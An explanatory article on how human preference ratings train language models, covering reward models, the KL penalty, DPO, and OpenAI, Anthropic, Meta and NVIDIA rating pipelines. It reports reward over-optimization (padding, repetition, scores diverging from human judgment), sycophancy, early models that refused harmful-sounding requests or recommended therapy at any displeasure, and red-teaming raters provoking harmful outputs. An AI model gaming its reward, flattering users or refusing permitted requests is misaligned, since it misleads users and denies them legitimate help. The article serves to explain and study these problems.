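# Human preference-rating platforms for language models

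## How human ratings are used to train a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The model can then produce fluent prose and code, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Human ratings are one of the main ways to turn it into a usable assistant. People read the model's responses and record which are better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more like those. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version for text.

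A rater is a person who judges model responses. A preference rating platform consists of the system that shows raters the responses and stores their judgments, and the arrangements for recruiting raters and delivering the data.

Developers train models on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. Lambert also points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Where a right answer exists, as in a mathematics exercise or a program that has to pass tests, developers can check responses automatically, and much recent training works that way. They use preferences for questions without a right answer, and Lambert's examples in *Lecture 8* of his course are which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

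### One rating from start to finish

The basic unit of most preference data is a comparison, in which a rater chooses between two responses to the same prompt. For example, the prompt might be "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon changes shape." A developer might take it from a list that raters wrote or from requests that users have sent. The model writes two responses, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Response A has four sentences and suggests walking around a lamp with a ball. Response B is three times as long, names all eight phases and is more exact. A rater reads both and picks A. The platform saves the comparison as a row containing the prompt, both responses and the choice.

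Developers use thousands of human ratings to train a second model, called the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number meant to predict how much raters would like the response. Developers usually build it from a copy of a language model, replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs this number.

The language model then goes back into training. It writes new responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. No person reads these responses, so the rater's choice about the Moon affects the language model only through the reward model. That choice slightly shifts the scores of all responses that resemble response A or response B, including explanations of very different subjects.

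Before collecting comparisons, developers usually train the language model to imitate example answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this sequence, in which the resulting supervised model generates the responses for the first comparisons.

### What each kind of judgment keeps and loses

A comparison records which of two responses a rater preferred and very little else, so the chosen response can still be wrong. If both responses wrongly said that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, the rater could still pick the clearer one, and the stored row would have the same form as one where the chosen response was correct.

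On some platforms, raters also indicate how much better one response is than another. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces a choice. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. On other platforms, raters rank several responses. Ranking four responses provides six pairwise comparisons, but the rater reads only four texts.

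An absolute rating is a score for one response on its own, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. It records how good the response is, so two bad responses can both get a 1. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and two responses that differ slightly often get the same score. Developers can turn absolute ratings into comparisons by pairing a response with a lower-scoring one for the same prompt. They can't do the reverse, because however many times raters choose A over B, their choices don't show whether A is good. Most developers train on comparisons and keep absolute ratings as supporting information.

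A thumbs up or down records one bit of information about one response, which the user rates without seeing an alternative. Rating takes about a second, so a popular product can gather huge numbers of ratings. However, a thumbs down doesn't distinguish a false answer from a rude or long one, and the data leaves out users who press neither button. Methods such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization can train a model on these ratings, but they have been used less than methods that train on comparisons.

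Written feedback, such as "Too many names for a ten-year-old", records the reason for a rating, which numerical ratings do not. However, a training algorithm needs a number or a target text, so a person or another model must first convert the comment, and developers make little use of written feedback. A rubric, a written list of weighted criteria for grading a response to a given task, avoids some of this work by setting out the reasons in advance.

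### From choices to scores

The standard way to get from "the rater picked A" to a score is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

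The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, the odds are about 2.72 to 1 in its favor, which is a 73% preference. A gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss, a penalty for poor prediction, using the natural logarithm:

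$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, its predicted probability that the rater will pick A is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

Suppose 100 raters judge the pair and 73 pick A. The average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0 and 0.58 with a gap of 1. With a gap of 3 it rises to 0.86, because each of the 27 raters who picked B adds a loss of about 3.05. The loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the actual share, at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.99, so the fitted gap settles near 1. If all 100 had picked A, a larger gap would always lower the loss, and only the other data and the limited length of training would limit the gap. Real datasets seldom have 100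 judgments of one pair, so the reward model has to estimate something like the 73% from many similar pairs.

Adding 10 points to every response to the Moon prompt would not change any predictions. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers commonly shift the scores so that some reference set averages zero. The formula also assumes that people's preferences are consistent. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, though real people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians that shares the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Lambert's book, add that the basic model gives all raters the same underlying preferences, so it can't distinguish 27 people who consistently prefer exactness from 27 accidental choices.

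### Training against the reward model

Training a language model to get the highest possible scores from the reward model goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgment and the training also reinforces its errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of models that summarize Reddit posts, raters edited summaries to improve them, and some of the edits also made the text shorter. A separate group of people preferred these shorter, improved versions 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored them higher only 62.6% of the time. A language model trained hard against such a reward model will drift toward longer summaries.

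Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximize, averaged over many prompts and the responses $y$ that the model writes to them, is

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, $p_{\text{now}}(y)$ is the probability that the model in training produces that response to the prompt, and $p_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a response might score 2.0 after training has made it 150 times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.5 and the net score is about 1.5. A response that scores 1.8 and whose probability hasn't changed has no penalty, so its net score is higher,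 at 1.8.

The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so engineers call the penalty a KL penalty. The traditional algorithm for the maximization is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the model can move in any one update. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual implementation applies the reward score once, at the end of the response, and spreads the penalty over the tokens, the word fragments that make up the text.

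The summarization study also tested the effect of the penalty by training several models against one reward model, with penalties from strong to weak, and having raters compare the results with summaries written by people. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, raters' preference for them fell while the predicted preference did not, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human judgment. Extreme cases of over-optimization are easy to spot. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and tidy mathematical reasoning that leads to very wrong answers. Milder cases, such as padding, can be mistaken for quality.

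The choice of $\beta$ also determines how much of the raters' disagreement the model preserves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the ideal model multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. In the Moon example, the gap is 1, and we can assume the starting model was equally likely to write either response. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal model writes A 2.72 times as often as B, which reproduces the raters' 73% split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times as often. Real training stops well short of the ideal but moves the model in the same direction, so a moderate majority among raters can become nearly uniform behavior in the model.

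Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal model so that the score of a response equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:
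$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}(\text{chosen})}{p_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}(\text{rejected})}{p_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}\right).$$
At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for an even split. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. DPO takes much less computation because the model doesn't have to write new responses during training. Lambert describes an odd side effect in which the chosen response also becomes less probable. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it still drops if the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

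### Whose responses the raters judge

Both methods depend on which texts the raters read. On-policy data consists of judgments of responses written by the model in training or a recent version of it. Such data is useful because the model's responses change during training. Suppose that after a round of training, the model has begun to open every answer by praising the question. The earlier comparisons contain no examples of such praise, so the reward model's scores for it are unreliable. With DPO, training on a pair of texts that the model would almost never write mostly adjusts probabilities that were already close to zero. Developers therefore often collect some ratings, train the model, and then collect ratings of its new responses.

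Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found, in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, that on-policy data (the model's own responses) is not always better. They trained several models with DPO, using another model instead of human raters to label the pairs. They then measured how often each trained model's responses beat a set of reference responses, correcting for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been tuned extensively, rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own responses but only to 27.7% with a fixed dataset from other models. Zephyr, which had had only supervised training, rose from 8.1% to 13.7% with its own responses and to 20.8% with the fixed dataset. After a round on the fixed dataset, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 3.0 from more of the fixed data. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse when its first round used its own responses.

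Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later needs good ones close to its own writing. That seems plausible for models of this size, though the labels came from a machine. A competing view is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Lambert cites two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen responses from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one. Developers collecting human ratings still usually aim to collect them on-policy, meaning on responses from the model being trained, but these ratings become outdated as the model changes.

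### When raters disagree

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. With two options and no ties, raters who flip coins will agree half the time, so 73% agreement is only 23 percentage points above chance. Some researchers report Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. If chance agreement is 50%, then 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

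Even careful raters can disagree often. If 73% of people prefer response A over response B, two people chosen at random will both pick A 53% of the time and both pick B 7% of the time, so they will agree about 61% of the time. A reward model that always favored A would match 73% of individual choices, the highest accuracy possible on that pair. A reward model's accuracy is therefore best judged alongside how often raters agree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model matched raters' choices on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the raters matched each other (66.9%).

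Raters may disagree because they are careless, the instructions are vague, the two responses are equally good, or they want different things. The agreement percentage alone doesn't show which. Better instructions would reduce disagreement caused by vagueness, but not disagreement caused by real differences in taste. High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are good either, since raters who all mistake confidence for accuracy will also agree with each other.

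### The four parts of a platform

Any rating platform has four parts: its interface, its raters, its stored record and its route into training.

The interface determines whether raters can declare a tie, whether they can explain their choice, and how many responses they see at once. Small details of the interface may matter, but there is little research on them. Lambert mentions that people can think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it answers too quickly.

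The raters may be paid workers, specialists, volunteers or customers, and their terms of work affect how long they spend on each judgment. One open question is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses. That person knows best what the prompt meant, but may favor responses that agree with them. Training on such judgments encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

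The stored record can consist of only a prompt, two responses and a choice. Adding a rater identifier lets developers see whether the same people keep disagreeing. Adding the name and version of the model that wrote each response lets them identify which ratings are still on-policy. Such fields are hard to add afterwards, so the initial design of the record limits what anyone can later learn from it.

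Human ratings can be used to train a language model through a reward model, DPO, or a filter that picks examples for the model to imitate. Some ratings are not used for training. A product may ask its users to choose between two responses and use their choices only to compare versions of the model. The users would see the same two buttons whether or not their choices were used for training.

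## OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: the first documented rating systems

Between March 2022 and July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published a long paper on how they had used human ratings to turn a language model into an assistant. The companies have since replaced those models, but the papers are still the fullest public accounts of how a large AI developer collects ratings. Lambert considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods behind it, and that outsiders don't know how much of the latest models' training data comes from human judgments and how much from AI judgments. Companies probably disclose so little largely because good ratings are expensive and would help competitors.

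### OpenAI's contractors and their instructions

OpenAI made InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. To collect ratings, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor. They kept the group small to stay in close contact with it, and they answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. In the final tests, raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained on these ratings to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

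Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged texts that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared these answers with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing grade of 6, though the researchers applied them loosely. OpenAI wanted a team with varied knowledge but could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates to list the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. Of the 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

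Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. OpenAI told them in a notice on the page that it might use their prompts for training. It filtered out personal information and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them written by customers. Raters wrote the rest, mainly to get the process started, because customers seldom typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3. When judging responses to customers' prompts, raters had to guess what the customer wanted, and they skipped a prompt if its purpose was too unclear.

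OpenAI published an excerpt from its instructions to raters, which define three goals. A helpful response follows the user's intention, even if the question is badly worded, and doesn't ramble. A truthful response doesn't invent facts or accept a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should correct the question instead of answering that the reason is unclear. A harmless response avoids physical, psychological or social harm to people and damage to property, institutions or the environment.

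These goals can conflict, and the excerpt puts truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. A rater could still choose the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. However, these rules applied only to the final evaluations. When raters produced the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first, so the reward model learned from judgments that followed a different priority from the published one. That fits Ouyang and colleagues' view that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even if the result could do harm.

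OpenAI also told raters to reward humility about what is known, and the researchers suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknown factors.

### Why nine responses give 36 pairs

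A rater first scored each response separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. The reward model learned from the rankings, excluding ties.

Each prompt had between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI's 33,000 prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties.

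The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a rater misreads the best of nine responses and puts it last, that one mistake reverses eight pairs. Ranking also hides circular preferences, because a rater who places A above B and B above C has automatically placed A above C.

The linked pairs caused a practical problem as well. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they simply shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new judgments less well. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so training could adjust the reward model eight times on the same text. The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses before making any adjustment:

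$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose a rater ranks four responses and the reward model scores them, from best to worst, 2, 1, 0 and −1. Three pairs have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31 each, two have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13 each, and one has a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.05. The total is 1.24, and dividing by the number of pairs, 6, gives 0.21. This division gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as a prompt with four. Otherwise it would have six times the weight. The method also takes less computation, since the reward model scores each response once and uses that score in every pair.

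### Testing InstructGPT on other raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 percentage points), about the same as the 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarization study, although the InstructGPT prompts covered a much wider range of tasks. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of the comparisons, so it's impossible to tell from most of the training data where raters would have disagreed.

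To check whether InstructGPT pleased only the 40 people whose judgments were used to train it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of raters from the same suppliers. These held-out raters took no screening test and produced no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They also agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the original raters. The screening test therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for consistent ratings, unless the held-out raters got easier comparisons.

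The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the remaining one. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the judgments of raters they had not learned from, compared with 72.4% for raters they had. The small drop suggests that the reward models learned preferences that the raters shared. It is weaker evidence that other people share them, because all the raters came from the same labor market and took their instructions from the same researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to the preferences of their raters and, through the instructions, to their own preferences, not to "human values" in general.

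### Anthropic's raters judge in the middle of a conversation

A month after OpenAI published its design, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described one in which raters judged responses while chatting with the model. Unlike most of OpenAI's raters, they wrote the prompts themselves, asking for help with any task that involved text. After each message, the rater saw two responses, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones. The rater picked the more helpful and honest response, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

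Raters recorded each choice on a scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert reports that the scale had eight points. Anthropic told raters to choose a button near the middle if the responses were equally good or equally bad. It excluded the comparisons with the weakest preferences from the dataset and weighted the rest equally.

Anthropic recruited most of its raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that pays by the task, and the rest on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. At first, about 20 people on Mechanical Turk produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of raters' conversations with the models and kept the people who wrote well and on varied subjects, guessing that they would also judge responses well. They did not select raters by how often their choices matched the researchers' own. The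 regular group eventually had about 30 people, who talked with the researchers on Slack every day. When raters reported that some models were slow to respond, Anthropic raised the pay for tasks that used them.

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked one. But they did tell raters that "lying isn't helpful" and gave them a guide with examples. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The guide recommends a response that advises a slow, controlled introduction and a separate safe space for each animal. It rejects a response that gives similar advice but attributes it to the assistant's son Cody, because an AI assistant has no son.

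The warnings did not make raters check facts reliably, and the researchers had not expected them to. Raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, though these are about the easiest kind of falsehood to detect.

The researchers later judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 73%, which measures how often raters agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, since their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Still, they call the agreement poor. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned from the raters, possibly because a reward model combines many people's judgments, so each person's mistakes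 have less effect.

Keeping only the raters with high agreement scores would have tended to exclude the people who asked the hardest questions. Anthropic tried having raters review each other's conversations, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. As conversations became more sophisticated, it was harder to say which response was better.

### What went wrong with red-teaming

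Anthropic collected its data on harm through a separate task called red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Raters tried to make the model do something bad, such as help plan a bank robbery or use abusive language. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from it. Anthropic used these choices to train the reward model to give the more harmful response a lower score.

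This arrangement was good for exploring the model's harmful behavior, but Bai and colleagues concluded that it was poor for teaching the model to behave well. Because each conversation continued from the worse response, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request beyond the first turn. A model could score very well by saying that it couldn't answer. Some early versions overdid this and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They compared this to the work of a hostage negotiator, but their dataset contained almost nothing that could teach a model to do it.

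They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other developers to have raters choose the better response in red-teaming too. But in early versions of the task, some raters were confused about having to provoke harmful behavior and then choose the least harmful response, and made mistakes.

The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness ratings, and vice versa. Reward models trained on a mixture could predict both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions. By December 2022, Anthropic no longer needed the human red-teaming labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human ratings for helpfulness and used AI judgments for harmlessness.

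### Retraining every week

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three stages:

- About 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons used responses from an early model that had not yet had any RLHF.
- Another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons used stronger responses. The early model usually wrote 16 candidates, and a reward model picked the best one to show.
- The last 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, used responses from RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

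Each week, the researchers collected comparisons of the latest models' responses, combined them with the earlier comparisons, trained new reward models on the full set, and used those reward models to train a new assistant. They wanted more ratings of very good responses, which were rare in the earlier data.

The final model's improvement can't be attributed to the weekly rounds alone, because that model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one model on the 44,000 early helpfulness comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Raters clearly preferred the second model, so the newer comparisons were more useful than the same number of old ones.

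Newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched raters' choices 74% of the time on data from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. This is expected if both responses are good and differ only slightly. RLHF also makes a model's responses more alike, which can leave raters with less variety to judge. Anthropic reduced this problem by showing raters several versions of the model at the same time.

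### Meta's million comparisons

Meta used a similar procedure but collected almost nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic's three stages combined. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding raters and the existing ones got faster.

Meta had also paid people to write example answers, but it stopped after 27,540. When the researchers examined 180 examples, they found that the model's own responses were often as good as the human ones, so they put more of the effort into comparisons. They also noticed that data from different vendors and platforms could lead to models of markedly different quality, but they don't say which vendors did well.

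Meta's prospective raters took four tests. One was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. Another had 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, candidates graded and ranked responses to 31 questions and passed if they matched the research team's preferences on more than 26. In the last, they wrote responses to at least six prompts.

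A rater at Meta wrote a prompt and chose between two responses generated by different versions of the model with different amounts of randomness. The rater then marked the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". Touvron and colleagues used pairs instead of longer rankings because they wanted as many different prompts as possible. OpenAI had used longer rankings, which gave up to 36 pairs from one prompt.

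Meta asked raters for simple prompts at first and for more complex ones later. As the model improved, raters chose "negligibly better/unsure" far more often and "significantly better" less often. A typical comparison in the later batches therefore gave a weaker signal, although those batches were much larger.

Meta's raters judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines, so that a clear explanation of how to build a bomb wouldn't count as a good response just because it was helpful. In the safety task they also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety data the chosen response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta excluded every case where a rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that safer responses would also be better. This removed careless errors but would also have removed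 any considered disagreement with Meta's idea of safety.

Meta then trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it expected a single model to struggle with the conflict between them. The evidence that this was necessary is mixed. The helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, and the safety model on 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model led only narrowly, 64.5% to 62.8%, perhaps partly because the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons.

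Meta used the scores in training in two ways. For the first four versions of its chat model, Meta had the model write several responses to each prompt and then trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. After that, Meta added PPO, which OpenAI had also used.

### Adding a margin to the loss

Anthropic recorded the strength of each preference but gave every comparison the same weight. Meta put this information into the loss by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score gap:

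$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins. The small set ran from 1 for "significantly better" through 2/3 and 1/3 to 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". The large set used 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the same ratings.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. If the rater marked the chosen response as significantly better, the small set of margins gives a margin of 1, and the loss rises to −log σ(0), or 0.69. The reward model then has to widen the gap to 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31. With the large set, the margin is 3 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart harder. If the rater was unsure, the margin is 0 and the loss stays at 0.31.

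Meta tested the effect using helpfulness comparisons it had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons in which each reward model scored the rater's chosen response higher.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
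| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin helped by only about half a percentage point overall. The large set did slightly better than the small one on clear preferences and slightly worse on the closest pairs.

A margin can also make the scores overstate the share of raters who prefer a response. If all 100 raters in the earlier example, where 73 pick A, mark their choice as significantly better, a margin of 1 moves the best-fitting gap from 0.99 to 1.64. The Bradley–Terry formula would convert that gap to 84% instead of 73%, although the reward model still ranks the responses correctly. Touvron and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice, as the margin pushed scores toward the two extremes. They warn that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

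The strength labels were arguably more useful for checking the reward models than for training them. The safety model was right only 64.5% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 94.3% when raters found one response significantly better and 55.3% when they saw almost no difference. Errors on near-ties are much less worrying than errors on clear cases, and researchers couldn't have separated the two if raters had recorded only which response they preferred.

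### What the designs assumed about raters

OpenAI and Meta both tested candidate raters against answers from their own researchers, so a good rater was someone who judged as the researchers would. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) calls this role "extension", because raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. If a rater and a designer disagree, the designer has no reason to give way. Anthropic's design is closer to what Coyne calls "evidence", in which designers use raters' judgments to learn something they don't already know, in this case what people find helpful. On that view, 63% agreement with the researchers is less of a failure, though Anthropic's rules about lying show that it didn't leave everything to the raters. None of the three companies chose raters to represent the public, which would be a different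 role.

The companies also got their prompts from different people. At Anthropic and Meta, raters wrote their own prompts during work sessions and judged the responses. These prompts may differ from what customers ask for when they need something. OpenAI used real requests and accepted that raters would sometimes misunderstand them.

All three systems depended on raters' ability to recognize a good response by reading it, and Bai and colleagues give the clearest example of how this can fail. They tested their reward models on two human-written responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing the answer. In the other, the writer claimed to have searched Google and gave a confident explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors, when the real total is 538. The reward models scored the second response much higher. The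 test was somewhat unfair because the reward models had been trained only on text written by models. Still, the researchers concluded from their work that once errors become subtle enough, raters stop penalizing them and training no longer discourages them. The researchers did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

Meta's evaluations had a milder version of the same problem. On some factual questions, Llama 2 and ChatGPT both answered correctly, and raters preferred Llama 2's answer for its style. Touvron and colleagues therefore caution that Llama 2's better results on factual questions do not measure how often either model makes things up.

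### What each company released

For InstructGPT, OpenAI published its instructions to raters, pictures of its interface and the results of its rater surveys, but not the rankings, so outsiders can't check how raters followed the instructions. A year later, Touvron and colleagues listed the open preference datasets they had used, which included comparisons from two other OpenAI projects but none from InstructGPT.

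Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness data later. Bai and colleagues hoped that releasing such data would become standard practice. Both datasets were public by the time Meta built Llama 2, and Meta used them. It trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons along with its own safety data, so the judgments of Anthropic's red-teamers also influenced Llama 2.

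Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic before it, Meta released its Llama 2 models. It described its 1.4 million comparisons in detail, including the average prompt length in each weekly batch, but did not release them.

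## HelpSteer: what a stored rating contains

The chipmaker NVIDIA also trains language models and publishes human ratings of their responses for anyone to use, even in commercial products. Lambert calls NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the largest recent releases of human preference data. Outsiders can use them to trace a judgment from the rater's instructions to the finished reward model.

In June 2024, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released absolute ratings of 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Four months later, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added comparisons of the same responses, which raters had made in the same sessions as the ratings. In March 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released comparisons on 40,476 new items, including some on programming and science and some in 13 languages other than English.

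### Who rated the responses

Scale AI, which had also supplied raters for InstructGPT, recruited about 1,000 raters in the United States for HelpSteer2. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA kept only the users' messages and removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because the raters weren't qualified to judge them. Most of the responses came from NVIDIA's own models.

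Three raters judged each item. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, two more raters judged the item, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per item.

HelpSteer3-Preference needed specialists to rate science and code prompts. The science raters had a relevant degree, and the code raters had worked as software engineers. Scale AI managed the specialists and the general raters, while the translation company Translated managed the multilingual raters. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

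### One record, field by field

One example in NVIDIA's instructions to raters uses a prompt for four actions that increase oxygen emissions, listed under lowercase letters starting with d. Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants under d to g. Response 2 uses capital letters and recommends exercise, with the mistaken explanation that faster respiration releases more oxygen.

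A HelpSteer2 rater scores each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The example has no attribute scores, so the ones here are illustrative.

| Attribute | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 1 |
| Correctness | 4 | 1 |
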